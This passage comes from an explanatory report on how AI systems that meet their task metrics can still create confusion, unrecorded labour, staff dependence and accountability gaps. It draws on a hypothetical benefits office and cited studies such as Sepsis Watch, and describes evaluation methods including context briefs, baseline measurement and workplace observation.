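# Hidden labour, dependence and accountability gaps in AI systems that meet their performance targets

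## What performance targets measure and what they leave out

Organisations usually judge an artificial intelligence (AI) system by task metrics, which measure how well it does the task they gave it. These include correct answers, minutes per case and cases per week. Organisations set a target for each metric and call the system a success once it meets them. A system can meet all its targets and still confuse the people who use it, create work that nobody records or pays for, leave staff unable to manage without it, and make it unclear who answers for its decisions. Most of the ideas that explain these effects are older than today's AI and come from studies of housework, offices and industrial plants, many published in the 1980s.

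### What the figures count

In machine learning, the technique behind most current AI, a program is said to learn if its performance at a task, on some chosen measure, improves with experience. Thomas and Uminsky (2020), in *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI*, list some of the choices behind such a measure, including whether a half-right answer earns partial credit and how to weigh false alarms against misses. They also argue that any metric is only a proxy for what people care about. One of their examples is a model that appeared to predict strokes from patients' medical records. Its best predictors included accidental injuries, benign breast lumps and colonoscopies, which make no sense as risk factors for a stroke. Whether a stroke appeared in the records depended on the patient getting to a doctor, receiving the right tests and leaving with the right billing code, so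 the model mostly picked out people who use a lot of health care.

A proxy becomes less reliable when someone's job depends on it. In the 2000s, English hospitals had a target for waiting times in emergency departments. Official figures showed 90% of patients waiting less than four hours, but only 69% of patients in a survey reported a wait that short. Thomas and Uminsky, who take these figures from a case study by Bevan and Hood, write that to meet the target, some hospitals cancelled operations to free staff for the emergency room, kept patients queuing in ambulances, and put stretchers in hallways so they could call them beds.

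Those figures were misleading because people had distorted them. Figures reported honestly also leave things out, and these omissions are harder to notice because nobody has done anything wrong.

In an invented example, a benefits office decides claims for housing support and sends out 200 decision letters a week. Five caseworkers used to write the letters. Now an AI system, which the office leases from a software company, reads each claim file and drafts a letter that gives the decision, the amount and the reasons. A caseworker reads the draft, changes it if necessary, and sends it under their own name. The office has two targets: at least 95% of letters must be correct, and a letter must go out within two working days of the file being complete. Each month a supervisor compares a sample of letters with the files. The office meets both targets comfortably, and 96% of the drafts are correct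 before a caseworker makes any changes.

The accuracy figure is the number of letters the supervisor found correct divided by the number the supervisor checked. It is the same whether a caseworker spent one minute or forty on a draft, and whether or not a claimant telephoned three times to ask what the letter meant. The speed figure covers the time from when the file is complete to when the letter reaches the post tray, so it leaves out whatever the claimant does afterwards. The accuracy check also does not test whether the claimant understood the letter, because the supervisor compares the letter only with the file.

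Skill is hard to observe while the system is running. A caseworker who can work out an award by hand and one who no longer can will send identical letters until the system goes down. Responsibility can't be determined from the letters either, because it is a relation between people that depends on who knew enough, who had the power to change the decision and whose duty it was to do so.

### Four effects, and how one leads to another

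Confusion means that somebody draws the wrong conclusion, or none, about what a system's output means, what it is based on or how far to trust it. Hidden labour is work that a system needs or causes but that its performance figures exclude, and much of it is unpaid. Dependence is reliance that leaves a person or organisation unable or unwilling to do the work adequately without the system. An accountability gap exists where nobody combines the knowledge, authority and duty to answer for a decision and correct it.

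Each of these can occur alone, but they can also contribute to one another, as the benefits office illustrates. Suppose a draft letter tells a claimant that the award "reflects the applicable amount after adjustment". The caseworker cannot tell from this which rule the system applied. To find out, they must open the file, look up the rule and redo the sum, which takes fifteen minutes. The verification burden is the time and effort that such checks require. At forty letters a week, each caseworker would need ten hours to check them all thoroughly, but the office leased the system to save time and has set aside only three.

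Because 96% of drafts are correct, a caseworker who spends those ten hours checking will find only one or two errors a week. So the caseworker begins to skim, then checks only the letters that look odd, and eventually approves drafts without checking them. This can happen to diligent caseworkers too. The office can't detect this from its performance figures, because letters go out faster and accuracy stays above 95%, a target the drafts met before anyone read them.

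After a year of this, the newest recruit has never worked out an award without a draft, and the older staff are slower at it than they were. Then one of the week's eight wrong letters cuts off a family's support, and the family falls behind on its rent. The complaint goes to the caseworker named at the bottom of the letter, who was supposed to catch the mistake but lacked the time, and by now perhaps the skill. The software company knows how the system produces its drafts but has no dealings with claimants, and the manager who set aside three hours never saw the file. The caseworker is in what Madeleine Clare Elish calls a moral crumple zone, where a person takes the blame for an automated system they could barely control.

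Dependence also adds to the verification burden, because a caseworker who has lost the skill of calculating awards takes longer to check them. Caseworkers may accept a clear draft faster than a muddled one, so an office that reduces confusion by making drafts clearer can make careless approvals worse.

These problems differ from failures at the system's task. The eight wrong letters are task failures; a large enough sample will reveal them, and the remedy is a better model or better data. A more accurate model would not help a claimant who cannot follow a correct letter. It could even weaken the checking, because at 99% accuracy a caseworker would meet one error every two and a half weeks and have still less reason to look. A rough test is to ask whether the problem would remain if every letter were correct. The calls from puzzled claimants and the loss of skill would remain. Misplaced blame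 strictly would not, since it takes an error to trigger it, but the gap behind it already existed in how the office had divided up the work.

### Where the ideas come from

The usual term for unseen work, "invisible work", comes from the sociologist Arlene Kaplan Daniels. *Invisible Work* (Kaplan Daniels, 1987) starts from the everyday definition of work as whatever people have to do to get paid. Activities outside that definition lose standing and then go unnoticed. Kaplan Daniels was thinking of women's unpaid labour at home and of the effort that keeps daily life and institutions going. The term spread so widely that *Mechanisms of invisibility*, a later literature review, found little agreement on what invisibility means or what produces it.

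*Layers of Silence, Arenas of Voice* (Star and Strauss, 1999) is probably the most useful source for an evaluator. It argues that no work is visible or invisible in itself. People see work through indicators, such as straining muscles, a finished object or a changed state of affairs, and they negotiate over which indicators count. A task metric is one such indicator. The paper is about computer systems for cooperative work, and the podcast Talking About Organizations summarises its cases as ones where the worker, the product of the work or both disappear from view. At the benefits office, the caseworker is visible but their checking goes unrecorded. If a charity volunteer spends an evening explaining a letter to a claimant, the office has no record of the volunteer or the explanation.

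Indicators are especially likely to miss what Anselm Strauss called articulation work. *The Articulation of Project Work* (Strauss, 1988) defines it as "the specifics of putting together tasks, task sequences, task clusters" so that work flows. *Creating Sociological Awareness* calls it "a supra-type of work", that is, work whose object is other work. Everyone on a project does some of it. A few people have it in their job description, while secretaries, in Strauss's example, do a great deal of it without the title. It often becomes explicit only when something disrupts the routine, as a new AI system does, and people have to remake their arrangements. Somebody at the benefits office has to decide what happens to the claims the system cannot read, and who tells the telephone team. Researchers use the term repair work for this kind of adjusting and explaining in hospitals.

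In *Shadow-Work*, Ivan Illich (1980) looked outside the organisation and used the term "shadow work" for the unpaid work that an industrial economy demands as a complement to its goods and services. He distinguished it from subsistence, such as growing one's own food, and from badly paid labour, because shadow work feeds the formal economy and earns nothing. His examples include housework, shopping, commuting, cramming for exams and "compliance with bureaucrats", the last of which fits a benefits claimant trying to decipher a letter. Illich wrote that people are selected for wage labour but "put" into shadow work. The concept is too loose to use for measurement, since Illich also included the stress of consumption and much of family life, and treated the whole as a form of bondage. An evaluator can still ask who works unpaid so that a service can run, without adopting Illich's theory of industrial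 society.

Ruth Schwartz Cowan's *Less Work For Mother?* in Invention & Technology reports that early time studies found the average American housewife did fifty to sixty hours of housework a week. Half a century later, after the arrival of the electric washer, the vacuum cleaner and the refrigerator, the average was the same. Laundry took 5.8 hours a week in 1925 and 6.2 in 1964. Cowan gives two main reasons. Households stopped paying laundresses and commercial laundries, so the housewife did that work herself. Standards also rose. People changed their sheets and underwear more often, and by the 1980s the average housewife was washing roughly ten times as much, by weight, as her mother had. The car similarly added work, because grocers and bakers stopped delivering once customers could drive, and customers had to collect their own goods.

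Later estimates soften the claim about hours. Ramey (2009), in *Time Spent in Home Production in the Twentieth-Century United States*, linked old time diaries to modern surveys and found that women of prime working age did about six fewer hours of housework a week in 1965 than in 1900, and another twelve fewer by 2005. Part of the disagreement may arise because Cowan's averages are for housewives, while Ramey's also cover employed women. But men's weekly hours rose by thirteen over the century. Ramey's 2008 working paper on the same data puts the average for the whole population, including children and old people, slightly higher at the end than at the start, so a century of appliances changed who did the housework more than it changed the amount.

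Something similar happened in synthetic biology, a field that redesigns organisms and relies on robots and machine learning. One of four University of Manchester researchers who studied the field summarised their findings in The Conversation. Robots let scientists test more hypotheses, which gave them more data to check and standardise. The scientists also had to train, clean, repair and supervise the robots. This work earned them little credit because science rewards publications and grants, and managers, who spent less time in the lab, were often unaware of it.

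Some hidden labour takes place long before an office leases an AI system. People label the examples used to train models and screen the violent or obscene material that users post. Unlike Cowan's housewives, they are paid, but the public seldom knows they exist. Gray and Suri (2019), in *Ghost Work*, studied them for five years through surveys, experiments and more than 200 interviews in the United States and India. One worker, Joan, in Houston, could earn about $40 in a ten-hour day from tasks that included judging pictures social media users had flagged as offensive. Gray and Suri expected such jobs to keep appearing, because each time software becomes able to do one task, people want another that it cannot yet do. They call this pattern the paradox of automation's last mile. The work has continued and has spread to more highly qualified people. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes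 a workforce that includes professionals facing layoffs, underemployed writers and new graduates with advanced degrees. Some of the work is also unpaid. Rahman and Sultana (2025), in *Digital Labor*, reviewed 143 papers and report that payment by the task does not cover time spent waiting for work or learning the tools. Koebler (2026), in *'AI Is African Intelligence'*, found that labellers and moderators in Kenya were still underpaid. The Data Labelers Association is contesting their conditions, and Dachwitz (2026), in *Datenarbeiter:innen hinter KI vereinen ihre Kräfte*, reports a new initiative to link data workers across countries.

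### The person who watches the machine

Bainbridge (1983) made the classic argument about dependence in *Ironies of Automation*, which dealt with process plants and flight decks. She observed that designers who think operators are unreliable automate whatever they can and leave the operator an arbitrary collection of tasks that nobody could work out how to automate. The operator's job is then to monitor the automatic system and take over when it fails, and automation makes people worse at both.

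Taking over from an automated system requires skill, which decays without use. An experienced operator who has spent months monitoring may have lost some of that skill, but will have to step in when something has already gone wrong and the plant needs better handling than usual. Bainbridge suspected that the first automated plants relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, which later generations of operators could not be expected to have.

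Watching is no easier, because experiments on vigilance had shown that even a highly motivated person cannot effectively watch a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Making the operator keep a log does not help, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Bainbridge also called it impossible for operators to judge the decisions of a computer that was installed because it decides better than they do, and she described their job as "very boring but very responsible". She cited a study by Ephrath in which performance was worse with a computer's help, because the operators made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to their workload. Her last irony is that the most successful systems, which rarely need a human, may require the most spending on human training.

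How much of this applies to an office is debatable. The half-hour limit does not transfer directly, because a caseworker reads text rather than watching a dial, errors turn up weekly, and no letter needs an answer in seconds. The point about practice transfers more easily, and so does the point about judgement, at least if the system comes to know the housing rules better than the staff do.

Bainbridge's operators lose abilities through lack of practice once a system does the task. Nobody intends this deskilling, but the labour theorist Harry Braverman used the same word for something more deliberate. *Labor, Capital, and Machine* (Qin and Cheon, 2026) describes his account, in which managers break a job into narrow steps and keep the planning for themselves, making workers cheaper and easier to control. Critics have replied that Braverman romanticised craft work and treated workers as passive.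 Both processes can occur in one office if caseworkers get out of practice and management then decides that approving drafts is a junior job.

### When the extra work is worth it

Cowan's evidence is also the best reason not to treat every added hour as a loss. Laundry took as long in 1964 as in 1925, but it was no longer drudgery, and families had cleaner clothes. Cowan doubts that anyone who has washed a sheet by hand without hot running water would want to go back. Labour takes energy as well as time, and a machine can save one without the other. Fifteen minutes spent checking a draft is likewise no loss if writing the letter used to take an hour. A time account, which records the minutes saved and spent and by whom, can establish whether that is the case.

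Reliance on a good tool is often sensible too. Before vaccines and antibiotics, a case of pneumonia could mean six months of bed rest, and mothers taught their daughters how to nurse the sick at home. Most families now depend on medicines and have lost much of that skill, and it would be odd to ask them to keep it up. Whether reliance is sensible depends on how reliable the tool is and what happens when it fails. Bainbridge likewise recommended automatic shutdown where shutting a plant down is simple and cheap, because the operator's rusty skills then matter much less. If the benefits office loses its system for a day, its letters go out a day late, but if the system applies a wrong rule for three months and no one on the staff can recognise the error, claimants go short of rent.

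The defence is strongest when the person who does the extra work also gets the benefit, as when the housewife who washed more sheets slept in cleaner ones. But a household that dismissed its laundress saved a wage because the housewife took over the work, and nobody put a price on her hours. At the benefits office, staff save time on drafting, but the claimant spends an evening puzzling over the letter. An evaluation that covers only the office will record the time saved and omit the claimant's evening.

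## Deciding what to look for before the evaluation starts

An evaluator cannot look for everything, and what they choose to look for limits what they can find. Their first job is therefore to collect people's worries about a system and turn them into things somebody could observe.

In *Reality Check*, Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) argue that the usual tests of AI give little help with this. They distinguish a system's first-order effects, which are its immediate outputs, from its second-order effects, which are the longer-term consequences of people using it. Benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks that a computer can run and score, measure first-order effects. They are fast, and buyers can use them to compare products. But nobody is using the system for real work during the test, so a benchmark cannot show whether people understand an answer, act on it or ignore it. To learn whether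 AI assistants improve the quality of work, Schwartz and colleagues look to programme evaluation, which studies a system's effects in actual use.

Schwartz and colleagues call for a new evaluation ecosystem built around shared testing hubs. Organisations would bring the questions they need answered, and academics, companies and civil society groups would run field tests in which hundreds or thousands of people use a system over several sessions. The researchers acknowledge that many people see such work as slow and expensive, that no infrastructure for it existed, and that even thousands of participants do not automatically yield conclusions about employment or education. Their position paper includes no trial showing that hubs lead to better decisions. Two of the researchers, Schwartz and Waters (2026), have since described one such hub in *Real-World AI Evaluation*. They say the Forum for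 Real-World AI Measurement and Evaluation (FRAME) at Virginia State University tests commercial systems with large panels of remote participants. A benefits office can start without a hub, because the first step is mostly reading documents and talking to people.

### From worries to a context brief

*Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification* (Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz, 2026) describes how to turn loose concerns about a system in a particular workplace into constructs, which are explicit definitions of what the evaluation should measure. *CIRCLE* (Schwartz, Westling and colleagues, 2026) sets out a longer procedure with six stages, starting with context specification, in which each stage produces a document for the next.

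Holmes and colleagues work through the example of a hypothetical publicly owned rail operator with 1,000 employees that wants to use AI in hiring rail operations controllers, a safety-critical job, across 20 regions. An outside vendor supplies the tool, which ranks applicants and includes a chatbot that human resources (HR) staff can question about each candidate. The example illustrates the procedure and contains no results. They say that it cannot stand in for observations of a real operator.

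The team begins with inputs, mostly documents the operator already has: the organisation chart, basic hiring figures, the vendor's description of the tool, emails about why someone commissioned the review, and the rules that apply to hiring. The team uses these to work out what the tool is for, who is involved and what constraints they work under. Holmes and colleagues acknowledge that the method is weakened because such documents are often incomplete or out of date.

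Elicitation means finding out what matters to the people involved, including things nobody has written down. In the example, the team maps the existing hiring process, interviews HR staff, hiring managers and senior leaders, and plans a mock-up for selected HR staff to try the scores and the chatbot. A language model can summarise policies and suggest interview topics, but it will not usually find the informal workarounds or time pressure that staff describe when asked. The UK government's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions*, updated in July 2025, suggests a "pre-mortem", in which participants assume the project has failed and propose reasons why. This probably makes it easier for junior staff to name a problem without seeming to oppose the project.

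In systematisation, the team groups and filters what people said and gives each remaining concern a name and a definition. Holmes and colleagues assign four questions from the rail operator to constructs. "Is this tool creating rework for my staff, or actually saving time?" comes under productivity. A question about staff losing critical skills comes under over-reliance, one about liability shifting to frontline workers under accountability, and one about who benefits and who takes on new risks under fairness and equity.

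Preliminary operationalisation connects each construct to something observable. The team writes down a linking mechanism, a plausible account of how the system's behaviour could lead to the outcome people worry about. At the rail operator, HR staff with many applications and little time may come to trust whoever is at the top of the list. They may also read the chatbot's summary before the application and let it shape their view of the candidate. The team would therefore look at how often staff override the ranking and in which direction, which document they open first, and whether anyone records the overrides.

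The results go into a context brief, which lists the people involved, the decision points, the constraints, the linking mechanisms, what remains uncertain and what evidence would settle it. The brief gives the evaluation's designers a reason to choose one method over another, but it does not fix the final metrics.

Holmes and colleagues expect evaluators who skip this step to credit or blame the AI model for effects that come from something else. If the rail operator's shortlists improve in the spring, the cause may be the ranking, or it may be two extra screeners who started in March. A team that never mapped the hiring process may not know about the screeners. Holmes and colleagues also expect these evaluators to fall back on measures that look rigorous but have little to do with what happens to people.

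The work on context specification comes from a small group of researchers. Reva Schwartz is an author of the position paper, the six-stage procedure, the FRAME paper and the rail example, and none of them compares evaluations that used context specification with evaluations that didn't. The government guidance recommends something similar, a "theory of change" that sets out how a project should produce its results, the assumptions behind it and the risks. Government evaluators use this for projects of every kind, so the basic idea does not depend on one group's work.

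### Following the rework question to the end

Holmes and colleagues address the rework question only by using the label "productivity". Most of the evidence they request in their sample brief concerns over-reliance. The label is also too broad to be of much use. By most definitions, a screener who processes more applications a day is more productive, even if the hiring managers send back half the shortlists.

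An evaluator at the rail operator would need a narrower construct. Rework could mean the time staff spend correcting, repeating or explaining work that the tool was supposed to finish. That includes the time of both the hiring manager who rejects a shortlist and the screener who then draws up another. It excludes the time a screener spends checking a ranking that turns out to be sound. The evaluator needs to count that time separately, as part of the verification burden, because the remedies differ. A clearer display may shorten the checks, but it will not correct a bad shortlist.

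Several indicators follow from the definition. The evaluator could count the shortlists hiring managers return, the candidates screeners move up or down by hand, and the minutes each of these takes. A private spreadsheet with a screener's own ranking would be another indicator.

The evaluator then has to decide which of these they can learn from testing the tool's output and which require watching people use it. Testers could run 300 old applications through the tool and compare the chatbot's summaries with the files. They would learn how often a summary omits a licence or invents a previous job, and so how much there is to correct. To learn whether a busy screener notices the mistake, how long the correction takes and who makes it, someone has to observe the hiring round. Observation is needed even if the test finds no mistakes because, as Schwartz and Waters point out, a correct output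 can still require a lot of checking or rework. The ranking may be right, for example, but if the hiring manager wants reasons for it, a screener has to write them. To answer the second half of the question, whether the tool is "actually saving time", the evaluator also needs to know how long screening took before the tool arrived.

*CIRCLE* examines a different concern in more detail, that teachers and pupils will let a classroom chatbot make their decisions for them. One of its indicators is how often teachers check whether an AI-generated quiz covers what the class should learn. An evaluator could observe this in a week, whereas the term "over-reliance" alone doesn't specify what to count.

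Definitions written without watching people use the system will need revising. Schwartz, in *Shifting the AI Evaluation Lens*, recommends describing what people do with a system before judging it against set criteria. An evaluator would correct the definition over a few rounds of realistic trials before applying it widely. At the rail operator, an evaluator who spent a morning beside one screener might find that most of the extra work is answering emails from rejected applicants, which the draft definition only partly covers.

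Deciding what to look for matters even when a system already keeps usage logs. These logs cost almost nothing and give exact numbers, but Schwartz and Waters note that they show logins and rarely show how a tool fits into a task or when people give up on it. *When Less Is More* (Gong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) studies a Chinese medical-device company that required about 5,000 employees to send its AI assistant at least 200 queries a month and fined those who repeatedly fell short. Judged by query counts, the policy worked, since fewer than 15% of employees had tried the assistant before it began. But 31% of the queries under the 200-query target were repeats or had nothing to do with work, and 95% of the employees who used the assistant stopped at or before 220.

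The company later halved the target, and branches adopted the change at different times, so Gong and colleagues could compare them. The lower target cut queries by 30%. Repeated and off-task queries made up about 90% of the drop, and monthly sales per salesperson rose by 7%. A manager looking only at the query count would have concluded that staff were abandoning a useful tool. Gong and colleagues used the same logs, but they read the text of the queries and linked it to separate sales figures. Other companies have also made the mistake of treating usage as a measure of value. ABC News' *A flex in corporate America, AI ‘tokenmaxxing’ fades* (2026) describes employers retreating from a fad for using AI as much as possible, because costs rose without a similar rise in productivity.

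Difficulty of measurement can also narrow a legal requirement. At a 2024 workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Evaluation, Testing, and Oversight* (2025), Alex Givens of the Center for Democracy & Technology discussed a New York City law that requires audits of automated hiring tools for bias by race, ethnicity and sex. Givens said that when advocates asked why the audits did not cover disability, they were told that disability discrimination would be too hard to measure. Hanna Wallach of Microsoft Research argued at the same workshop that learning a little about a serious risk is far better than learning nothing.

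### Whom to ask

Managers and vendors are the easiest people to consult, but each knows only part of what happens. The manager of the benefits office sees the monthly report and would suggest measuring accuracy, speed and cost. The software company knows how the system behaves until a draft appears on the screen. Both also have reasons to hope the project succeeds. *CIRCLE* makes a related point about estimates of the financial return on AI. These estimates rely on surveys of executives, whose answers are more likely to reflect expectations and the message a company wants to send than actual changes in its operations.

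A caseworker could add the fifteen-minute checks to the list, and the telephone team could add the calls from confused claimants. The claimant never uses the system but is the only one who knows what it is like to receive the letter. The charity volunteer who explains the letter is even further removed from the system. An evaluator can find such people by tracing one letter after it is sent and asking each person who handles it who they turned to next.

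Holmes and colleagues would consult people who decide about the system, people who use it or will be affected by the findings, and people whom the choice of criteria could help or harm. Their own example falls short of this. They say it makes clear what matters to job candidates, but the interviews are with HR staff, hiring managers and senior leaders, and no listed activity involves asking candidates anything. The sample brief also leaves candidates out of its list of roles, perhaps only because it is short. *Reality Check* describes a better approach from an Alan Turing Institute workbook, which starts by identifying the groups a system is most likely to harm and then involves people in proportion to the risk. *CIRCLE* adds that evaluators can recruit people who do not use AI and give their answers extra weight, so that enthusiasts do not dominate the results.

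Evaluations of AI tools in British social work are a real example of an incomplete list. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, interviewed 39 social workers in 17 councils about tools that transcribe and summarise their meetings. *Call for stronger governance of AI transcription in social work* (Eichler, 2026) reports that many of them said the tools saved time, but that assessments of the tools put efficiency ahead of outcomes for people. Local Government Lawyer adds that the councils' evaluations left out the impact on people who draw on care.

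Evaluators can ask such people. Jed Meers of the University of York was due to speak on public attitudes to these tools at a February 2026 webinar held by CELCIS, a Scottish centre for children's care. CELCIS slides describe an experiment that randomly assigned 1,127 carers to one of three scenarios about someone called Alex, in which a social worker took notes by hand, used AI notes and checked them, or used AI notes unchecked. The carers judged whether the process treated Alex as a person, gave Alex enough control and collected enough information for a fair decision. Their answers differed significantly between scenarios on every criterion. They were fairly content with checked AI notes and strongly disliked unchecked ones. The carers were reacting to a story, not a real meeting, but hardly any of the criteria would have come up in a discussion about saving time.

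The councils' evaluations show what tends to happen when the organisation that pays for a study also defines success. This need not involve bad faith, since a council short of social workers has good reason to care about hours. At the National Academies workshop, Kenneth Holstein of Carnegie Mellon University said that even when evaluators invite frontline workers to take part, they rarely give them a real say in the measures. He recommended working out with workers what success would look like before anyone builds the tool. An office that leases a finished product can at least do this before signing the contract. It also helps if the brief records who raised each concern and, if one is removed, who removed it and why. A sponsor who wants to drop "claimants understand the letter" would then have to give a reason in writing.

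### What to record before the system arrives

An evaluator can't tell what a system has changed without knowing how things were before. The UK *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions* advises evaluators to document exactly how the existing process works before the new system replaces it, and to plan this early because AI projects can go live quickly. Some of this information will survive in archives, but the rest will be lost once the work changes.

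The time spent on each case is almost impossible to recover later, because the benefits office records the dates on each file but not how long staff work on each letter. For a few weeks before the launch, caseworkers should record the minutes they spend on a sample of letters and the type of claim each letter concerns. The telephone team should do the same for calls about letters. Without the type of claim, a run of simple cases after the launch could be mistaken for time saved by the system.

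The office also can't find out how well caseworkers did unassisted once they have spent a year with the drafts. Before the drafts are introduced, it could give every caseworker the same ten files, ask them to work out the awards by hand, and keep the scores and times.

Complaints usually leave a record, but the records from before and after the new system may not be comparable. If the office introduces a new complaints form along with the system, a fall in complaints may only mean that the form is harder to find. The evaluator should therefore save the old complaint categories and counts, and the figures for appeals and repeat calls, and note how people could complain at the time.

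The last item is who signs what. The archive will keep the name at the bottom of each letter, but not who worked out the award, who could overrule it, or whom a caseworker consulted about a difficult claim. A page of notes on how ten recent decisions were really made is enough to begin with. An office that cannot record all four items should start with the minutes and the skills, because no archive will contain them.

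Many evaluators arrive too late to do this. *Strengthening the evaluation of programme effectiveness through reconstructing baseline data* (Bamberger, 2009) reports that the problem is widespread in development projects and describes ways to reconstruct the missing information. BetterEvaluation lists methods from Bamberger's later work, including using administrative records, asking people to recall earlier conditions, and interviewing well-informed individuals or groups.

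Memory is a poor substitute for measurements taken beforehand, at least on the evidence of one careful test. *Can we trust shoestring evaluations?*, a World Bank paper by Martin Ravallion, asked households in an antipoverty programme in rural China how their living standards had changed since it began, then compared their answers with good surveys from before and after. The answers were only a weak and biased guide to the real change in household consumption. Households that started richer tended to remember more improvement than poorer households that had gained as much. Caseworkers may remember how long a familiar task took better than families remember their living standards from several years ago, but an evaluator should not count on it.

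The other way to recover the comparison is to have some people work without the system again, but they may refuse. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, ran an experiment in which software developers submitted tasks and METR randomly allowed or forbade AI on each one. A growing share of developers would not take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason, and one developer finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put some people off. It concluded that the results were unreliable and likely to understate how much AI sped developers up, since the missing tasks were the ones where developers expected AI to help most.

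A staggered launch avoids some of this trouble because people still waiting for the system provide the comparison. Gong and colleagues had a staggered launch by accident, because headquarters announced the lower target in a memo instead of a formal notice. Some branches took it for a guideline, and 15 of them were still enforcing the old target in December. The benefits office could stagger its launch on purpose by giving the system to two of its five caseworkers a few months before the others, although the comparison would be rough with so few people.

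## Observing and interviewing people at work

A context brief lists the work an evaluator expects to find. Someone then has to observe the work directly, because most hidden labour leaves no trace in a database, and some of it goes unnoticed even by the people who do it. In a field study, researchers watch people work, interview them, and compare what they do with the procedure they are supposed to follow. This mainly produces a description of tasks. It can establish that caseworkers telephone each other about confusing drafts, but separate measurement is needed to find out whether those calls cancel out the time the drafts save.

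### Where to stand and what to write down

Researchers who observe only one shift can miss problems that occur on another. *Stories from the Frontline* (Kang and Fox, 2022) describes 20 months of research at an American airport that was trying out four robots to scrub and disinfect its floors. The night shift polished the floors while the building was nearly empty. The day shift then put the robots out among passengers, who stepped into their path or tried to ride them, and the robots jerked to a halt and spilled water.

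At the benefits office, an evaluator should see an ordinary day, the days after a software update and, if possible, a day when the system is down. If the manager picks the days, they will probably be ones when work is going well. The evaluator should also sit with the telephone team, who don't use the system but hear from the people who receive its letters. Where an organisation has several offices, it helps to visit one where staff like the system and one where they complain about it.

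Shadowing means following one person for several hours and noting what they do and when. Kang and Fox made handwritten jottings and audio recordings on the spot, then wrote them up as field notes. They value observation because it picks up activities people would not think worth mentioning in an interview. Observers should keep what they saw separate from what they think it means. For example, "10.42, opens claim file, copies rent figure onto sticky note" is an observation, while "doesn't trust the draft" is a guess that the observer can ask about later.

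Through interviews, researchers can learn why people work as they do and what happens when no observer is there. The question "Does the system save you time?" invites an opinion, quite possibly one repeated from a manager. It is better to ask a caseworker to open the last letter they changed and explain what made them stop, what they looked up, whom they asked, and what they would have done before the system was introduced. With the file on the screen, they have less to remember and are less likely to recite the procedure.

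Some work is too scattered or too private for either method, such as a two-minute call to a colleague or a draft reread at home. Staff can instead keep a diary for a week, noting each time they leave a draft to check something, why, and for how many minutes. Ramey's figures on housework rest on such records. But a diary is one more chore, and people are most likely to skip it on a hectic day, when there is most to write down, so the evaluator should treat a blank page as missing information and not as a day without extra work.

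The evaluator then codes the material by attaching short labels to passages to find and compare similar events. The sticky note might get the labels "checks the amount" and "draft gives no reason". Some labels come from the context brief, and others should come from the notes themselves, an approach social scientists call grounded theory. Kang and Fox used this approach, reviewed their memos together each week, and arrived at themes such as how janitors diagnose a robot's errors. A second person should code a sample independently, since someone who set out to find rework may see it where there is none.

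### A step that was not in the procedure

The observer also needs a copy of the official procedure. Sepsis Watch, a prediction tool at Duke University Hospital in North Carolina, had an unusually detailed one. Sepsis is an extreme response to infection that develops within hours and can destroy organs. The tool, which came into use in November 2018, uses machine learning to estimate from medical records which emergency patients are at risk. *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care*, by Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues, sets out who does what. A nurse from the rapid response team, which attends to urgent cases throughout the hospital, checks the list of patients on a tablet and telephones the emergency physician about those at risk. The physician decides whether the patient needs treatment. If so, the nurse adds a standard note to the record and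 tracks the remaining steps.

*The Human Body is a Black Box* (Sendak, Futoma and colleagues, 2020) reports that the nurses read through the patient's chart before telephoning the physician, a step the design team had not planned for. One interviewee called this "due diligence", because the physician would ask questions and the nurse wanted the full clinical picture ready.

Nurses felt they had to do this because of how the work was arranged. Physicians did not see the Sepsis Watch screen, and the model's scores came without explanations. At the threshold for a high-risk warning, only about one warning in five was correct. So the nurse was calling a busy doctor, who made the decision, about a warning that was usually wrong and that neither of them could explain. An earlier alert system had sent its warnings straight to frontline clinicians. For some patients it fired more than 100 times a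 day, and staff cancelled 86% of the notifications. The Sepsis Watch team had nurses receive the warnings first to spare the doctors, so the nurses had to sort through them instead.

The anthropologist on the project was Madeleine Clare Elish, who coined "moral crumple zone". In *Repairing Innovation*, Elish and Elizabeth Anne Watkins argue that the tool broke existing working relationships, which people had to repair before the tool could be useful. According to a summary by Data & Society, which published the report, the rapid response nurses did most of this repair work. They managed the difference in rank between nurses and doctors and considered how to present a risk score to a particular physician. Data & Society's *disruption and repair*, which introduces a talk with a Duke nurse practitioner, adds that nurses used their knowledge of the team's schedules. The tool was available 99.34%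 of the time during the six-month pilot, a figure that would have been the same if the nurses had read no charts and worked badly with the doctors.

The evidence for all this comes from relatively few hours of fieldwork. *The Stakes of Uncertainty* (Elish, 2018), written before the launch, drew on about 20 hours of interviews and 15 of observation. The later paper reports totals of 27 interviews, with clinicians, technologists and administrators, and more than 30 hours of observation, or about two and a half twelve-hour shifts. That is enough to establish that nurses read charts before calling, but not how long they spent on it, how many calls they made or whether patients did better. The hospital had registered a separate trial to study patient outcomes.

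The people who built Sepsis Watch also co-wrote the paper, although Elish had separate funding. The paper describes the chart-reading as a practice that helped the tool fit in, and notes that nurses became expert at assessing sepsis from a distance. An evaluator working for the nurses might have recorded the same behaviour as a verification burden that nobody had put in the staffing plan. Both descriptions seem fair. The builders did recognise some of the human work, since the project created a full-time post for someone to work with the clinicians and departments the tool affected.

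Repair does not always succeed. In *The Darker Qualities of Repair*, Ruckenstein used documents and discussions with doctors to study Apotti, a Finnish health data platform, and found that disruptions persisted after it came into use. Doctors made corrective clicks, worked around the system and carried out what Ruckenstein calls cosmetic repair. Apotti is not an AI system, but the study gives reason not to assume that the extra work a new system creates is temporary.

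### Work that managers did not describe

Unlike the nurses at Duke, the airport's janitors had not helped design the technology they worked with and had no direct line to its makers. Kang and Fox began by shadowing the lead manager and shift supervisors for two to four hours at a time, and they interviewed administrators, public relations staff and the robot company's engineers. They found that this still left the experience of the people who worked beside the robots missing or partial.

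They then ran two half-hour workshops with sixteen janitors in total, just before the early shift. They met in a storage room because the break room was within earshot of the managers' offices. To start the conversation, they brought comic strips based on their observations, one of which showed a janitor receiving a radio call, with the thought bubbles left empty. They also followed two members of staff, at least one of them a shift manager, for four and a half hours each.

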